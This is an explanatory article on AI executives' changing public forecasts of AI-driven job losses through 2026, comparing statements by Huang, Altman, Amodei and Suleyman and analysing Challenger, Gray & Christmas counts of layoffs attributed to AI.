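# How Jensen Huang and Sam Altman played down AI job-loss warnings in May 2026

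## Who had predicted mass job losses from AI

On 25 May 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia that the story linking artificial intelligence (AI) to job losses was "just too lazy" (Tan, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says CEOs who blame AI for layoffs are giving a 'lazy' excuse*, 2026). The next day, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse" and had taken fewer white-collar jobs than he had feared (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*, 2026). The remarks made news because heads of AI companies, including Altman, had warned for years that AI would eliminate a great many jobs, and some still did. That same week, Chris Olah, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican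 of a "real possibility" that AI would displace human labor on a very large scale (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026).

Nvidia designs the processors on which AI companies train and run their models, and its sales grow as those companies expand. *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs* (Shibu, 2026) describes it as the most valuable company in the world. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot it launched on 30 November 2022. It sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and access to the underlying models, which other businesses build into their products. Altman came to AI from startups. According to a biography in The Singju Post, he founded Loopt, a location service for mobile phones, and in 2014 became president of Y Combinator, an incubator that funds young companies.

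### Tasks, jobs and three ways of counting losses

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan or checking an invoice, and a job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. A radiologist reads scans but also talks to patients and advises surgeons, so software that reads scans well takes over one task without necessarily eliminating the job. Displacement is the loss of a job, or part of its work, to a machine.

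Researchers often start from AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. Much of the public alarm about automation goes back to a similar kind of estimate. Atkinson (2025), of the think tank ITIF, recalls that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47 percent of US employment at risk from new technologies in 2013. Frey and Osborne rated how susceptible occupations were to automation, but a susceptible job can survive for decades if machines stay expensive, customers object or managers are slow. The actual effect on jobs depends on adoption, which is firms' use of AI in their ordinary work.

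Layoffs, job losses and unemployment are also different things and can change separately. Suppose an accounting firm employs 100 junior auditors. Each year 20 leave for other employers, and the firm normally hires 20 graduates to replace them. If it buys AI software and stops hiring, a year later it will have 20 fewer jobs without having laid anyone off. The effect on unemployment depends on what the 20 graduates it would have hired do instead. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, so the graduates raise it while they search, but not if they take work in a café or give up looking. Conversely, a company may make headlines by dismissing 1,000 programmers, even though most of them have new jobs within two months.

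A warning that "jobs will go" could therefore refer to any of these measures, and most executives who gave such a warning did not say which one they meant.

### Altman's early warnings

Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* traces Altman's statements back to 2015, when he was telling people, "My job is to help people destroy jobs." The remark gives no number, occupation or date, and it reads as much like a startup investor's wry description of his work as a forecast. Later, while still president of Y Combinator, he told a New York Times conference that AI might well replace most jobs as people now know them. Tangermann's *Y Combinator CEO* reports that he also expected a flood of new "human to human jobs" to follow.

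Altman made his bluntest statement about job losses in 2023, when he told The Atlantic, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (Andersen, 2023, *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*). He also complained, as Gizmodo notes, that many people working on AI pretended it would only ever be "a supplement" to human workers. He did not say how many jobs would go or how soon, and some jobs disappear in every decade, so the claim is modest despite its certain tone.

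Altman was softer elsewhere in 2023. He told US lawmakers that AI would automate some jobs entirely but that there would be "far greater jobs on the other side of this". Parr quoted the remark in *AI Will Destroy Jobs* while calling for a contingency plan. In India in June, an interviewer asked Altman whether a workforce that did so much rote work should worry. He conceded that "some jobs will go away" because AI could do certain tasks, but said the world would still want more software even if every developer's output tripled (Fortune, 2023). By October, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that "we are really going to have to do something about this transition".

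Others at the time went further. Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early backer of OpenAI, told the same October conference that within ten years AI would be able to do "80% of 80% of all jobs", or 64 percent of present work if all jobs count equally. That figure describes what AI could do and does not show how many people would still have jobs. Elon Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that a point would come "where no job is needed", but set no date.

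### Numbers and deadlines in 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" his company and others would have an AI able to work as a "sort of mid-level engineer". He expected this to eventually reduce the need for human programmers.

People kept returning in later arguments to a forecast that Dario Amodei made at the end of May 2025. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and had been vice president of research at OpenAI before he left to start the company. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column "A white-collar bloodbath", he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Such jobs include junior analyst, paralegal and junior programmer. Amodei named technology, finance, law and consulting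 as the fields most at risk.

The unemployment figure is the more extreme part of Amodei's forecast. *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar jobs* (Ma, 2025) gives the US rate for June 2025 as 4.1 percent. In a labor force of roughly 170 million people, a rise to 10 percent would add about 10 million unemployed, and a rise to 20 percent about 27 million. Amodei could be right about entry-level work but wrong about unemployment if firms stopped hiring juniors and those juniors found worse jobs.

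Amodei's prediction depended on companies changing how they used AI. Anthropic's usage research showed people using AI mainly for augmentation, meaning help with work they still did themselves. Amodei expected companies to move toward automation, with AI doing the work, in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios described how job losses might follow. Employers would stop opening new positions and stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace existing staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole assignments on their own. Because layoffs would come last, anyone watching only layoffs would notice the losses late.

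Amodei said AI "could" cause mass job losses, and he presented the warning as a reason to act. He proposed a "token tax", under which the government would collect and redistribute perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. He also said one very possible scenario was that cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job. Atkinson answered within days that Amodei should know better, because people had lived through technological disruptions before and adapted. That precedent is real, but it does not settle how quickly AI will displace workers, and Amodei's claim was largely about speed.

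Jim Farley, chief executive of the carmaker Ford, made the broadest forecast of that summer. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in late June, he said AI would "replace literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." He included senior as well as junior workers, and he said AI will replace them, where Amodei had said "could". Farley set no deadline and gave no method for arriving at one half, and TechSpot noted that he did not elaborate. He made the forecast in a speech about vocational training, to support his argument that the country neglects skilled trades. He put the shortage of workers at 600,000 in factories and nearly half a million in construction, as Ma reports. According to The Autopian, he said right after the forecast that AI would not replace the people putting up power lines or building factories.

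### Warnings that came with reassurance

Altman spoke about jobs repeatedly in these months, nearly always pairing warnings of losses with predictions of benefits. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his blog, he listed "whole classes of jobs going away" among the "very hard parts" of what was coming. In the same sentence, he predicted that the world would grow rich quickly enough to consider policies it could not afford to consider before. He wrote that people would "figure out new things to do and new things to want", as they had after the industrial revolution. He also said on the Uncapped podcast that jobs would go but that people always find new things to do.

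He gave his fullest account on 22 July 2025 at a conference on bank capital rules, where Michelle Bowman, the US central bank's vice chair for supervision, asked him about the labor market. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he began by saying that "no one knows what happens next" and that the economy was too complex to predict. He then said that entire classes of jobs would go away and entirely new ones would come.

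When a banker in the audience asked for specifics, Altman said some areas were "totally, totally gone". He gave the example of customer support, where a caller could now reach an AI that answered at once and, he claimed, made no mistakes. He expected medicine to stay largely as it was. He considered ChatGPT already a better diagnostician than most doctors, but he did not want to entrust his own health to it without a human doctor involved. He thought programmers would do well, saying that each was now ten times as productive while the world wanted a hundred or perhaps a thousand times more software. If demand grew a hundredfold and output per programmer tenfold, the world would need ten times as many programmers. He gave a timeframe only for disruption from robots, which he expected to become "a really big thing for society to reckon with" in three to seven years.

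Altman's summer warnings named one specific occupation but were vague about total job losses. Headlines tended to keep only the specific warnings. *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) was an exception, reporting both that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" and that Altman would feel lucky to be graduating at that time. TechRadar's article on Farley's speech, *AI will leave a lot of white-collar people behind*, had already named OpenAI and Nvidia among the companies that thought such fears were overdone.

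He grew more worried about the near term. In December 2025 he called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer". By March 2026, about ten weeks before Sydney, he was warning that "the next few years are going to be a painful adjustment", with "very intense and uncomfortable debates" about how to reshape society (Fortune, 2026).

### Amodei and Suleyman in early 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in a 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". A second Axios *Behind the Curtain* column, "Anthropic's warning to the world", quoted his prediction that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". He added that AI more capable than everyone might arrive in only one to two years. The percentage and time span match his May 2025 prediction, but "disrupt" is a weaker verb, since a job can be disrupted without disappearing. Fortune (2026) still reported that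 he predicted the jobs would be "eliminated".

The two parts of that passage seem inconsistent, because machines that surpass everyone within two years might be expected to affect more than half of junior office jobs, and to do so in less than five years. According to Ojha's summary of the essay in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei limited his forecast to entry-level work over several years because many large companies move cautiously. But he thought their caution would only delay the effects. Startups would help hesitant firms use AI or, where that failed, replace them with competitors that needed far fewer people. In the second case, whole organizations would disappear before individual jobs did. This makes his forecast harder to dismiss by pointing to slow uptake in established companies, but also harder to test, because a period with few job losses is consistent with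 it too.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest deadline. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2024, he called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools". In an interview published by the Financial Times on 11 February 2026, he forecast "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said AI would fully automate most tasks of people who work "sitting down at a computer", such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, "within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* article.

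Suleyman said "tasks", a word he later insisted on, but several outlets reported his prediction as being about jobs. TechSpot wrote that he expected AI to replace most white-collar jobs, and ARY News ran the headline *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026). His words alone do not support that reading, but his claim was still very strong. He predicted both "human-level performance", which describes what a model can do, and "fully automated" tasks, which would require offices to adopt AI on a scale and at a speed that Amodei, the more famous pessimist, did not assume.

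### Which warnings could be checked by May 2026

A forecast with a deadline can be proved wrong. The following shows where each one stood in the week Huang and Altman spoke, with its deadline counted from the month the speaker set it.

| Warning | What it covered | Period | Position in late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI able to work as a mid-level engineer | By end of 2025 | Deadline past |
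| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Period just opening |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs | January 2027 to January 2031 | Ahead |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most tasks in computer-based professions | February to August 2027 | Ahead |
| Khosla, October 2023 | AI able to do 80% of 80% of jobs | By October 2033 | Ahead |
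| Farley, June 2025 | Half of all US white-collar workers | None given | No date to fail by |
| Altman, 2015 to July 2025 | Unspecified jobs; "classes of jobs" | None given for office work | No date to fail by |

Only Zuckerberg's deadline had clearly passed, and it was for what AI would be able to do. He seems to have been roughly right, since Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming behind Anthropic's products. He also expected companies to need fewer programmers, but gave no date for that.

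On 22 May, Suleyman's deadline was still nine to 15 months away, according to a scornful commentary from the Sydney university UTS (2026), published when the press repeated his prediction. Amodei's first forecast was almost exactly a year old. Because it gave a range of one to five years, ordinary unemployment in May 2026 would count against the fast version of the forecast, but the slow version could not be proved wrong until the fifth year was over.

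Altman's remark about customer support is a partial exception among the undated warnings, because he described the change as having already happened. A Fortune headline of 17 May 2026 described employment in overseas call centers as "still skyrocketing", which is hard to reconcile with his phrase "totally, totally gone". His warnings about office work in general were so unspecific that almost nothing in them could be proved wrong. He told the Sydney audience that he had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone "by now", but none of these earlier warnings gave such a deadline.

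## What Huang and Altman said, and how far each changed position

Huang and Altman spoke a day apart. Huang was assessing layoffs at other companies, and Altman his own past expectations. Some news reports said both men had changed their position, but Altman had only partly changed his and Huang had hardly changed his at all.

### Huang's interview in Taiwan

Tan reports that Huang spoke to Channel NewsAsia (CNA) in Taiwan soon after accompanying President Donald Trump to Beijing. The week before, the British bank Standard Chartered had announced plans to cut more than 7,000 jobs over four years. Its chief executive, Bill Winters, drew criticism for saying that technology was replacing "lower-value human capital", and later apologized. Huang did not name any company, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Slams ‘Lazy’ AI Job Loss Narrative*.

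Huang's main argument was about timing. He said AI had become "productive and useful only six months ago", so companies could not have been laying people off because of it two years ago. Six months before the interview was late November 2025. If that date is right, AI cannot have been doing the work of people who lost their jobs earlier, although employers might have cut staff because they expected it to do so soon. The argument does not cover later layoffs, such as those at the payments company Block, which dismissed about 4,000 people in February 2026. Shibu reports that Block's chief executive gave AI as the sole reason. Nor does it cover most of Standard Chartered's cuts, which were still to come. Huang still stated his conclusion in general terms, asking how people could "already" be losing jobs when AI had "just arrived".

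He seems to have been referring to agents when he spoke of useful AI. Earlier in May, he told the CNBC presenter Becky Quick on stage that AI had become useful "in the last several months", and named Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the turning point. The Milken Institute published the conversation as *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). He also told Quick that AI had spread throughout radiology over the past decade, so he almost certainly thought some AI was useful before late 2025.

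Huang told CNA that executives blamed AI for layoffs "to sound smart", which is a guess at their motives. His timing argument, if sound, shows only that the reason they gave was wrong.

He then complained that "we're scaring people and that's irresponsible". He wanted the industry to tell a balanced story that took safety and security seriously but was optimistic enough to make people want to take part. He had told Quick that the United States gained from the last industrial revolution by applying its inventions, and that frightened Americans might not use AI at all. But a warning can frighten people and still be correct, so this complaint isn't evidence about how many jobs AI will eliminate.

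Huang also said it was "very likely" that there would be more jobs in the next five years, because AI would make companies more productive and more profitable. He told workers that they would lose their jobs to somebody who had learned AI better, and compared AI with the personal computer, which in his view took nobody's job but left behind those who never learned to use it. That advice addresses who gets a job but not how many jobs there are. If one accountant with AI can do the work of two without it, and the firm has no extra work, the firm needs only one of them, however well both have learned to use AI.

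### What Huang had said before

Huang had held this view for at least a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*, reports a July 2025 CNN interview, six weeks after Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Huang said that higher productivity would lead to job losses only "if the world runs out of ideas". He argued that productivity and employment had risen together for 300 years because people always had more they wanted to do. He also said AI already "empowers people" and closes the technology gap between them. That is hard to reconcile with his later claim that AI had no productive use until late November, unless he again meant only agents.

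In February 2024 Huang looked forward to computers that "nobody has to program". He was talking about a skill and made no prediction about employment, and the remark is consistent with his usual distinction between a task, such as typing code, and the purpose of a job. But a student could reasonably have taken it as a reason not to study programming. By spring 2026 Huang was blaming other people for giving students that impression. In an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, he said it would be "hurtful" to convince graduates not to become software engineers if the country then needed more of them than ever.

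*Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) covers the rest of that interview, which took place about four weeks before the one with CNA. Huang called several predictions "ridiculous", including that AI would eliminate 50 percent of entry-level jobs, but did not name Amodei. He said such predictions came from chief executives like himself, who get the job, "adopt a God complex" and think they know everything. He estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years.

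That estimate does not directly address Amodei's warning, which was about office jobs. The main examples of new jobs that Huang gave Quick were in building chip plants, computer plants and data centers. A new construction job for an electrician is a real gain, but it does little for a paralegal who cannot find a first job. Huang's other example does concern office work. He said companies were hiring more software engineers than ever, even though programming was the first thing AI had learned to do well.

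In April, Huang had acknowledged that people were "really worried about their jobs" (Fortune, 2026). That month, at Stanford's business school, he also gave an early version of the line he would use with CNA, saying it was unlikely that most people would lose a job to AI, and "most likely that most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI". Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI*, presents this as a break with the pessimists. Taken literally, the statement is gloomier than anything Amodei has forecast, because it means most people will lose their jobs. Huang presumably meant that people who lose a job will lose it to a colleague with better skills.

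He made his clearest concessions to Quick. When she suggested that there would be some dislocation along the way, he answered "Absolutely." He said a graduate who was not an expert user of AI would lose out to one who was, and called this a "classic job dislocation". He also said that some jobs, such as answering the telephone, were "basically the task", which AI could now do. Overall, he said, AI would affect every job, create many and eliminate some. He also repeated his condition from 2025. If people had already thought of all the work they would ever want done, he said, "then I'll concede", and automation would make more and more of them unemployed.

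Huang's position in the CNA interview was therefore the same as in July 2025, though he stated it more rudely and left out the concessions. He expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create more. He retracted nothing, and he had not forecast dire job losses earlier.

### Altman's talk in Sydney

Altman appeared at the Sydney conference by video link and answered questions from Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank. The Reuters report carried by Carrier Management has the longest quotations about jobs. The bank, which hosted the event, also published its own account, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). The bank had an interest in the subject, since Reuters lists it among the companies that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs.

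Altman said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about the social and economic consequences. For example, he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now" than it had. He said he was "delighted to be wrong" and that his intuitions had been "just off". Reuters notes that he cited no jobs numbers.

Altman said he now understood better why the job losses had not come. He had let an AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, with a note saying that the reply came from "Sam's AI", but he later went back to answering some of them himself. He said the trial taught him that people care about dealing with other people, and that he could not imagine handing this part of his work to an AI any time soon. It also led him to expect a very different "jobs picture" from the one he had expected before.

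Altman's trial is weak evidence about office jobs in general. People who write to the head of OpenAI usually want his attention in particular, because he can make decisions. A client who receives a financial model from a bank may never learn which junior analyst built it, and will probably not mind if an AI did. Much entry-level work is anonymous in this way. The trial is better evidence that managers, salespeople and doctors will keep their jobs than that the junior workers Altman had worried about will keep theirs.

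In the bank's account, Altman also said the models were "incredibly smart" but the economy was "still very early" in adopting them, which is another possible explanation for why juniors kept their jobs. If slow adoption is the reason, the job losses he expected may only be delayed, whereas jobs protected by people's preference for dealing with people may last however good AI becomes. He did not say how much weight he gave to each explanation.

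Other parts of the talk suggest that he did not expect a long delay. He warned against the "psychologically convenient" belief that the changes were far off. He said AI coding tools were among the fastest-adopted technologies he had ever seen at large companies. He also expected AI to soon run all the time, working toward a company's goals without waiting for instructions. On whether AI was producing measurable gains in productivity and revenue, he asked for a little more time, but said he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking in May 2027.

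### What Altman took back

Altman's retraction covered only entry-level office jobs, and only the years up to May 2026. He said AI had eliminated fewer of these jobs than he had expected, not that it had eliminated none. His public warnings had set no deadline for office work, so he was correcting an expectation he had never stated publicly in that form. In the published accounts, he did not withdraw his older statements that whole classes of jobs would disappear, or his July 2025 claim that AI had already taken over customer support. He also defended having raised the alarm, saying he had seen "a real risk" that people should discuss. He added "and it still may", presumably meaning that the losses may still come.

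He then said he did not expect "the kind of jobs apocalypse" that some companies in the industry talk about. That allows for heavy job losses short of an apocalypse. Reuters dropped his "I don't think" from its opening sentence and reported him as saying flatly that AI would not lead to a jobs apocalypse. Axios went further and wrote that Altman had been wrong about projections that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs, but the only remark it quotes in support is the one about entry-level office jobs.

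Fortune called the talk a reversal. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, compares it with Altman's Uncapped podcast interview a year earlier. In that interview, Altman expected many jobs to go but did not believe that people's ability to find new things to do "ever runs out". He could give up the idea of an apocalypse and still hold both beliefs. Altman changed his mind about how soon the losses would come, and put more emphasis on people's ability to find new things to do than before.

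Altman also accused companies before Huang did of AI washing, which means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, he told CNBC-TV18 that there was "some AI washing", though he did not know the exact percentage. He also said there was "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs" (Rogelberg 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). He expected the effect to become "palpable" in the next few years, and new kinds of jobs to follow. His February statement was more careful than Huang's in May, because he allowed that some companies were telling the truth.

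Altman's March warning of a "painful adjustment" is consistent with what he said in Sydney, since an adjustment can be painful without being an apocalypse, but the two statements leave very different impressions.

### How AFP combined the two

The news agency AFP covered both appearances in one report, which CTV News carried. AFP opened by describing the most prominent figures in AI as "stepping back from dire predictions about mass unemployment", and named Huang and Altman in the next sentence. Later in the report, AFP contradicts this description of Huang by noting that he has long expected AI to create as many jobs as it displaces. Rogelberg's headline in Fortune was more accurate because it named Altman and Amodei but not Huang.

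AFP also changed the meaning of Altman's remark about an apocalypse. It quoted his phrase "some of the companies in our space" and then added, outside the quotation marks, "including his own". His words could include OpenAI, but they could just as well be a dig at Anthropic, and Axios used them to illustrate a split between the two companies. Given Altman's earlier warnings, the addition is fair comment on his record, but it presents the remark as an admission about OpenAI that he did not make.

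The report's account of Amodei contains a larger error. AFP wrote that he had predicted that if AI automated 90 percent of jobs, human workers would handle the remaining 10 percent. Amodei had talked about automating "90% of the job". At a firm with 100 analysts, AFP's version would leave ten employed, while Amodei's could leave all 100, each concentrating on the tenth of the work that AI cannot do. AFP presented the remark as a softening of his tone, but its wording would make the remark a forecast of enormous losses.

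Not all prominent figures were playing down AI job losses. When Meta cut 8,000 jobs that month, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was building toward a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work", Shibu reports.

### Amodei and Anthropic from May to July

Amodei made the 90 percent remark on 5 May, at a briefing in New York where he shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper and so can raise total use of it. If AI does nine tenths of a job, he said, the last tenth expands to fill the whole working day, and each person becomes about ten times as productive. For the number of workers to stay the same, customers would then have to want about ten times as much of what those workers produce.

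He immediately added a condition. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him as saying that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining an economy so hard might cause "this big disruption". Companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, and the second option "requires creativity". Three weeks later, Rogelberg wrote that Altman and Amodei were both admitting they had been wrong. This is true of Altman, but she quotes no such admission from Amodei.

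Anthropic's public warnings continued that month. On the day of Huang's interview, Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In a passage on the duty to the global poor, Olah (2026) said that if AI displaced workers "at very large scale", supporting them would be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". He gave no figure or date for the displacement.

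Amodei returned to the subject in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on his website. He sees a "decent possibility" that AI will cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever companies and governments do to prevent it. He says the loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI broadly replicates human thinking. When a machine replaces one skill, workers can move to jobs that need another, but a machine that can learn most skills may be able to do those jobs too. In a footnote, he adds that the pace of AI may overwhelm the usual ways economies adapt, including the Jevons paradox, which he had cited in New York a month earlier to reassure people.

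*Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Amodei as moderating in May and escalating again in June. The condition he attached in May makes the swing smaller than that, and his reasoning in June came largely from his January essay, which the footnote cites. He has changed more since May 2025. His June statement gives no deadline and no figure for job losses or unemployment, and "decent possibility" could mean almost any probability short of certainty, so nobody could prove the statement wrong by a particular date. But it is about permanent losses, which would be worse than a steep but temporary rise in unemployment.

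Amodei said he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom". He wrote that he warned about job losses so that governments and companies could prepare, and that Anthropic tried to help its customers do more with their existing staff. He proposed better statistics on displacement, incentives for employers to keep workers, and long-term income support if demand for labor fell permanently.

Anthropic published a more detailed plan alongside the essay. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) matches its proposals to the unemployment rate:

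- **About 5 percent.** The government would give Americans investment accounts, which could include shares in AI companies. It would also offer wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who have to take a worse-paid job, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles.
- **About 10 percent.** Unemployment benefits would last longer, and the extension would start automatically. Anthropic would also support government rules to slow the pace at which firms displace workers, as long as they applied to every firm.
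- **Above any historical peak.** The government would have to replace the incomes of a large share of the workforce for years. Anthropic mentions a universal basic income and levies on AI use as candidates, but says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for this case.

US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, so even the mildest of these cases assumed a slightly worse labor market than the real one. The low end of Amodei's 2025 forecast of 10 to 20 percent matches the middle case. The high end reaches the most severe case if Anthropic means the April 2020 peak of nearly 15 percent, but not if it means the 1933 peak of about 25 percent. The plan assigns no probability to any of the three cases, and Anthropic writes that it cannot say how much displacement there will be. The plan describes preparations and neither repeats nor withdraws Amodei's forecast.

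Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, took a calmer view in a July essay on X, writing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he did not expect it to cause a noticeable one within a year. His main reason was that AI's abilities were uneven. It could do parts of many jobs, but the US government's catalog listed no occupation in which Claude handled every task. He also acknowledged that hiring of young workers had weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI.

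Lichtenberg presents the essay as a rebuttal of Amodei, and it does count against the fast version of Amodei's forecast. But McCrory's prediction runs only to July 2027, while the range Amodei gave in 2025 runs to May 2030, so both could prove right. The two men disagree more clearly about what AI is. In January Amodei called it a "general labor substitute for humans", while McCrory described a tool that makes skilled people more productive and whose mistakes they still have to catch.

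### Huang and Suleyman after May

Huang grew more combative over the summer. In a mid-June interview with the Associated Press, carried by Fortune (2026), he said society needed to change with the arrival of AI. In July he said the idea that AI would destroy "half of the American jobs" was "complete nonsense". Axios (2026), which interviewed him at the opening of a factory in Texas, took this as an implicit challenge to other chief executives. But the best-known forecasts were narrower than the one he rejected. Amodei had spoken of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and even Jim Farley of Ford had referred only to white-collar workers.

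By September Huang was arguing mainly against the fear that AI would wipe out humanity. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that he put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and called AI leaders irresponsible for scaring the public. Two days after that report, Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, covered Huang's appearance at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. The title quotes Huang, though he had himself predicted in May that there would be more jobs within five years.

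Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft later defended his February forecast by pointing to its wording: "I said tasks." He had reason to complain, because Angelo wrote in April that Suleyman, like Amodei, expected AI to wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and within about 18 months.

| Speaker | Earlier claim | Later claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | July 2025: job losses only "if the world runs out of ideas" | May 2026: more jobs "very likely" within five years. July 2026: loss of half of American jobs is "complete nonsense" | The tone |
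| Altman | July 2025: entire classes of jobs will go and new ones will come | May 2026: fewer entry-level office jobs lost "by now" than he expected; no "jobs apocalypse", but the risk remains | His view of how soon losses would come |
| Amodei | May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2026: people may do the remaining 10% of each job. June 2026: "decent possibility" of lasting job loss | The later statements have no figure for losses and no deadline |
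| Suleyman | February 2026: AI will fully automate most tasks in computer-based professions within 12 to 18 months | "I said tasks" | Nothing in the forecast itself |

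## Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

When Huang called executives lazy, he was objecting to the reasons they give for cutting jobs. The best-known US record of those reasons comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it counts the job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by reason. The firm's *Challenger Report* (2026), the latest edition at the time of Huang's interview, counted 49,135 cuts blamed on AI since January. Its *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026), published on 4 June, added 38,579 for May alone, the most in any month since the firm began tracking AI as a reason in 2023.

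### How Challenger counts job cuts

Challenger bases its layoff counts on what employers disclose. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists Challenger's sources as company announcements, press releases and filings with the US financial regulator. The futures exchange operator CME Group (2026) adds mass-layoff data from state labor departments. For each announcement, Challenger records the number of planned job cuts and the employer's stated reason. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the resulting figures do not independently measure what caused each cut.

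Challenger counts each job cut under only one reason. The May report has 24 categories, and their figures add up to the total. Suppose a software company cuts 1,000 jobs because sales are flat, it hired too many people in 2021 and it wants more money for AI. All 1,000 will probably count as AI cuts if the company puts AI first in its announcement, but none will if it talks about "restructuring". The categories also overlap. Challenger lists "technological update (automation)" separately from AI, so somebody has to decide which category covers job cuts at a factory that installs smarter robots. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the April report that chemical makers mainly cited AI for their cuts this year, but that foreign competition was also driving cuts.

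Counts of AI layoffs can differ widely even when they draw on the same announcements. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists about 63,000 job cuts at Oracle, Amazon, Dell, Block and Meta in the first quarter of 2026, and says the companies gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason for almost all of them. Challenger's AI total for all US employers that quarter was 27,645. Some of the 63,000 jobs may have been outside the United States, but Challenger must also have listed many of the cuts under other reasons.

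The count covers planned job cuts, and CME Group warns that it does not separate layoffs due soon from those due later. Some of the jobs belong to people who will accept early retirement, and a company may drop its plan. If an employer stops replacing people who leave and does not announce it, those jobs are not counted.

### AI cuts rose while total cuts fell

Employers blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at 142,393 by the end of November. The table breaks down the 2026 total, with figures calculated by subtraction where Challenger's are cumulative.

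| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–April 2026 | 49,135 | 300,749 | 16% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June–July 2026 | 24,999 | 79,278 | 32% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The monthly figures vary widely because a few big announcements dominate them. More than half of the 2025 total came from October, when employers blamed AI for 31,039 cuts, as Fortune (2025) reported. In December they blamed it for 142. In 2026, AI cuts rose from about 1,300 at most in October to 20,992 in November. Judging the trend from May alone would overstate it, and judging it from October alone would understate it. Longer totals are more reliable, and employers blamed AI for 2.6 times as many cuts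 in the first 11 months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025.

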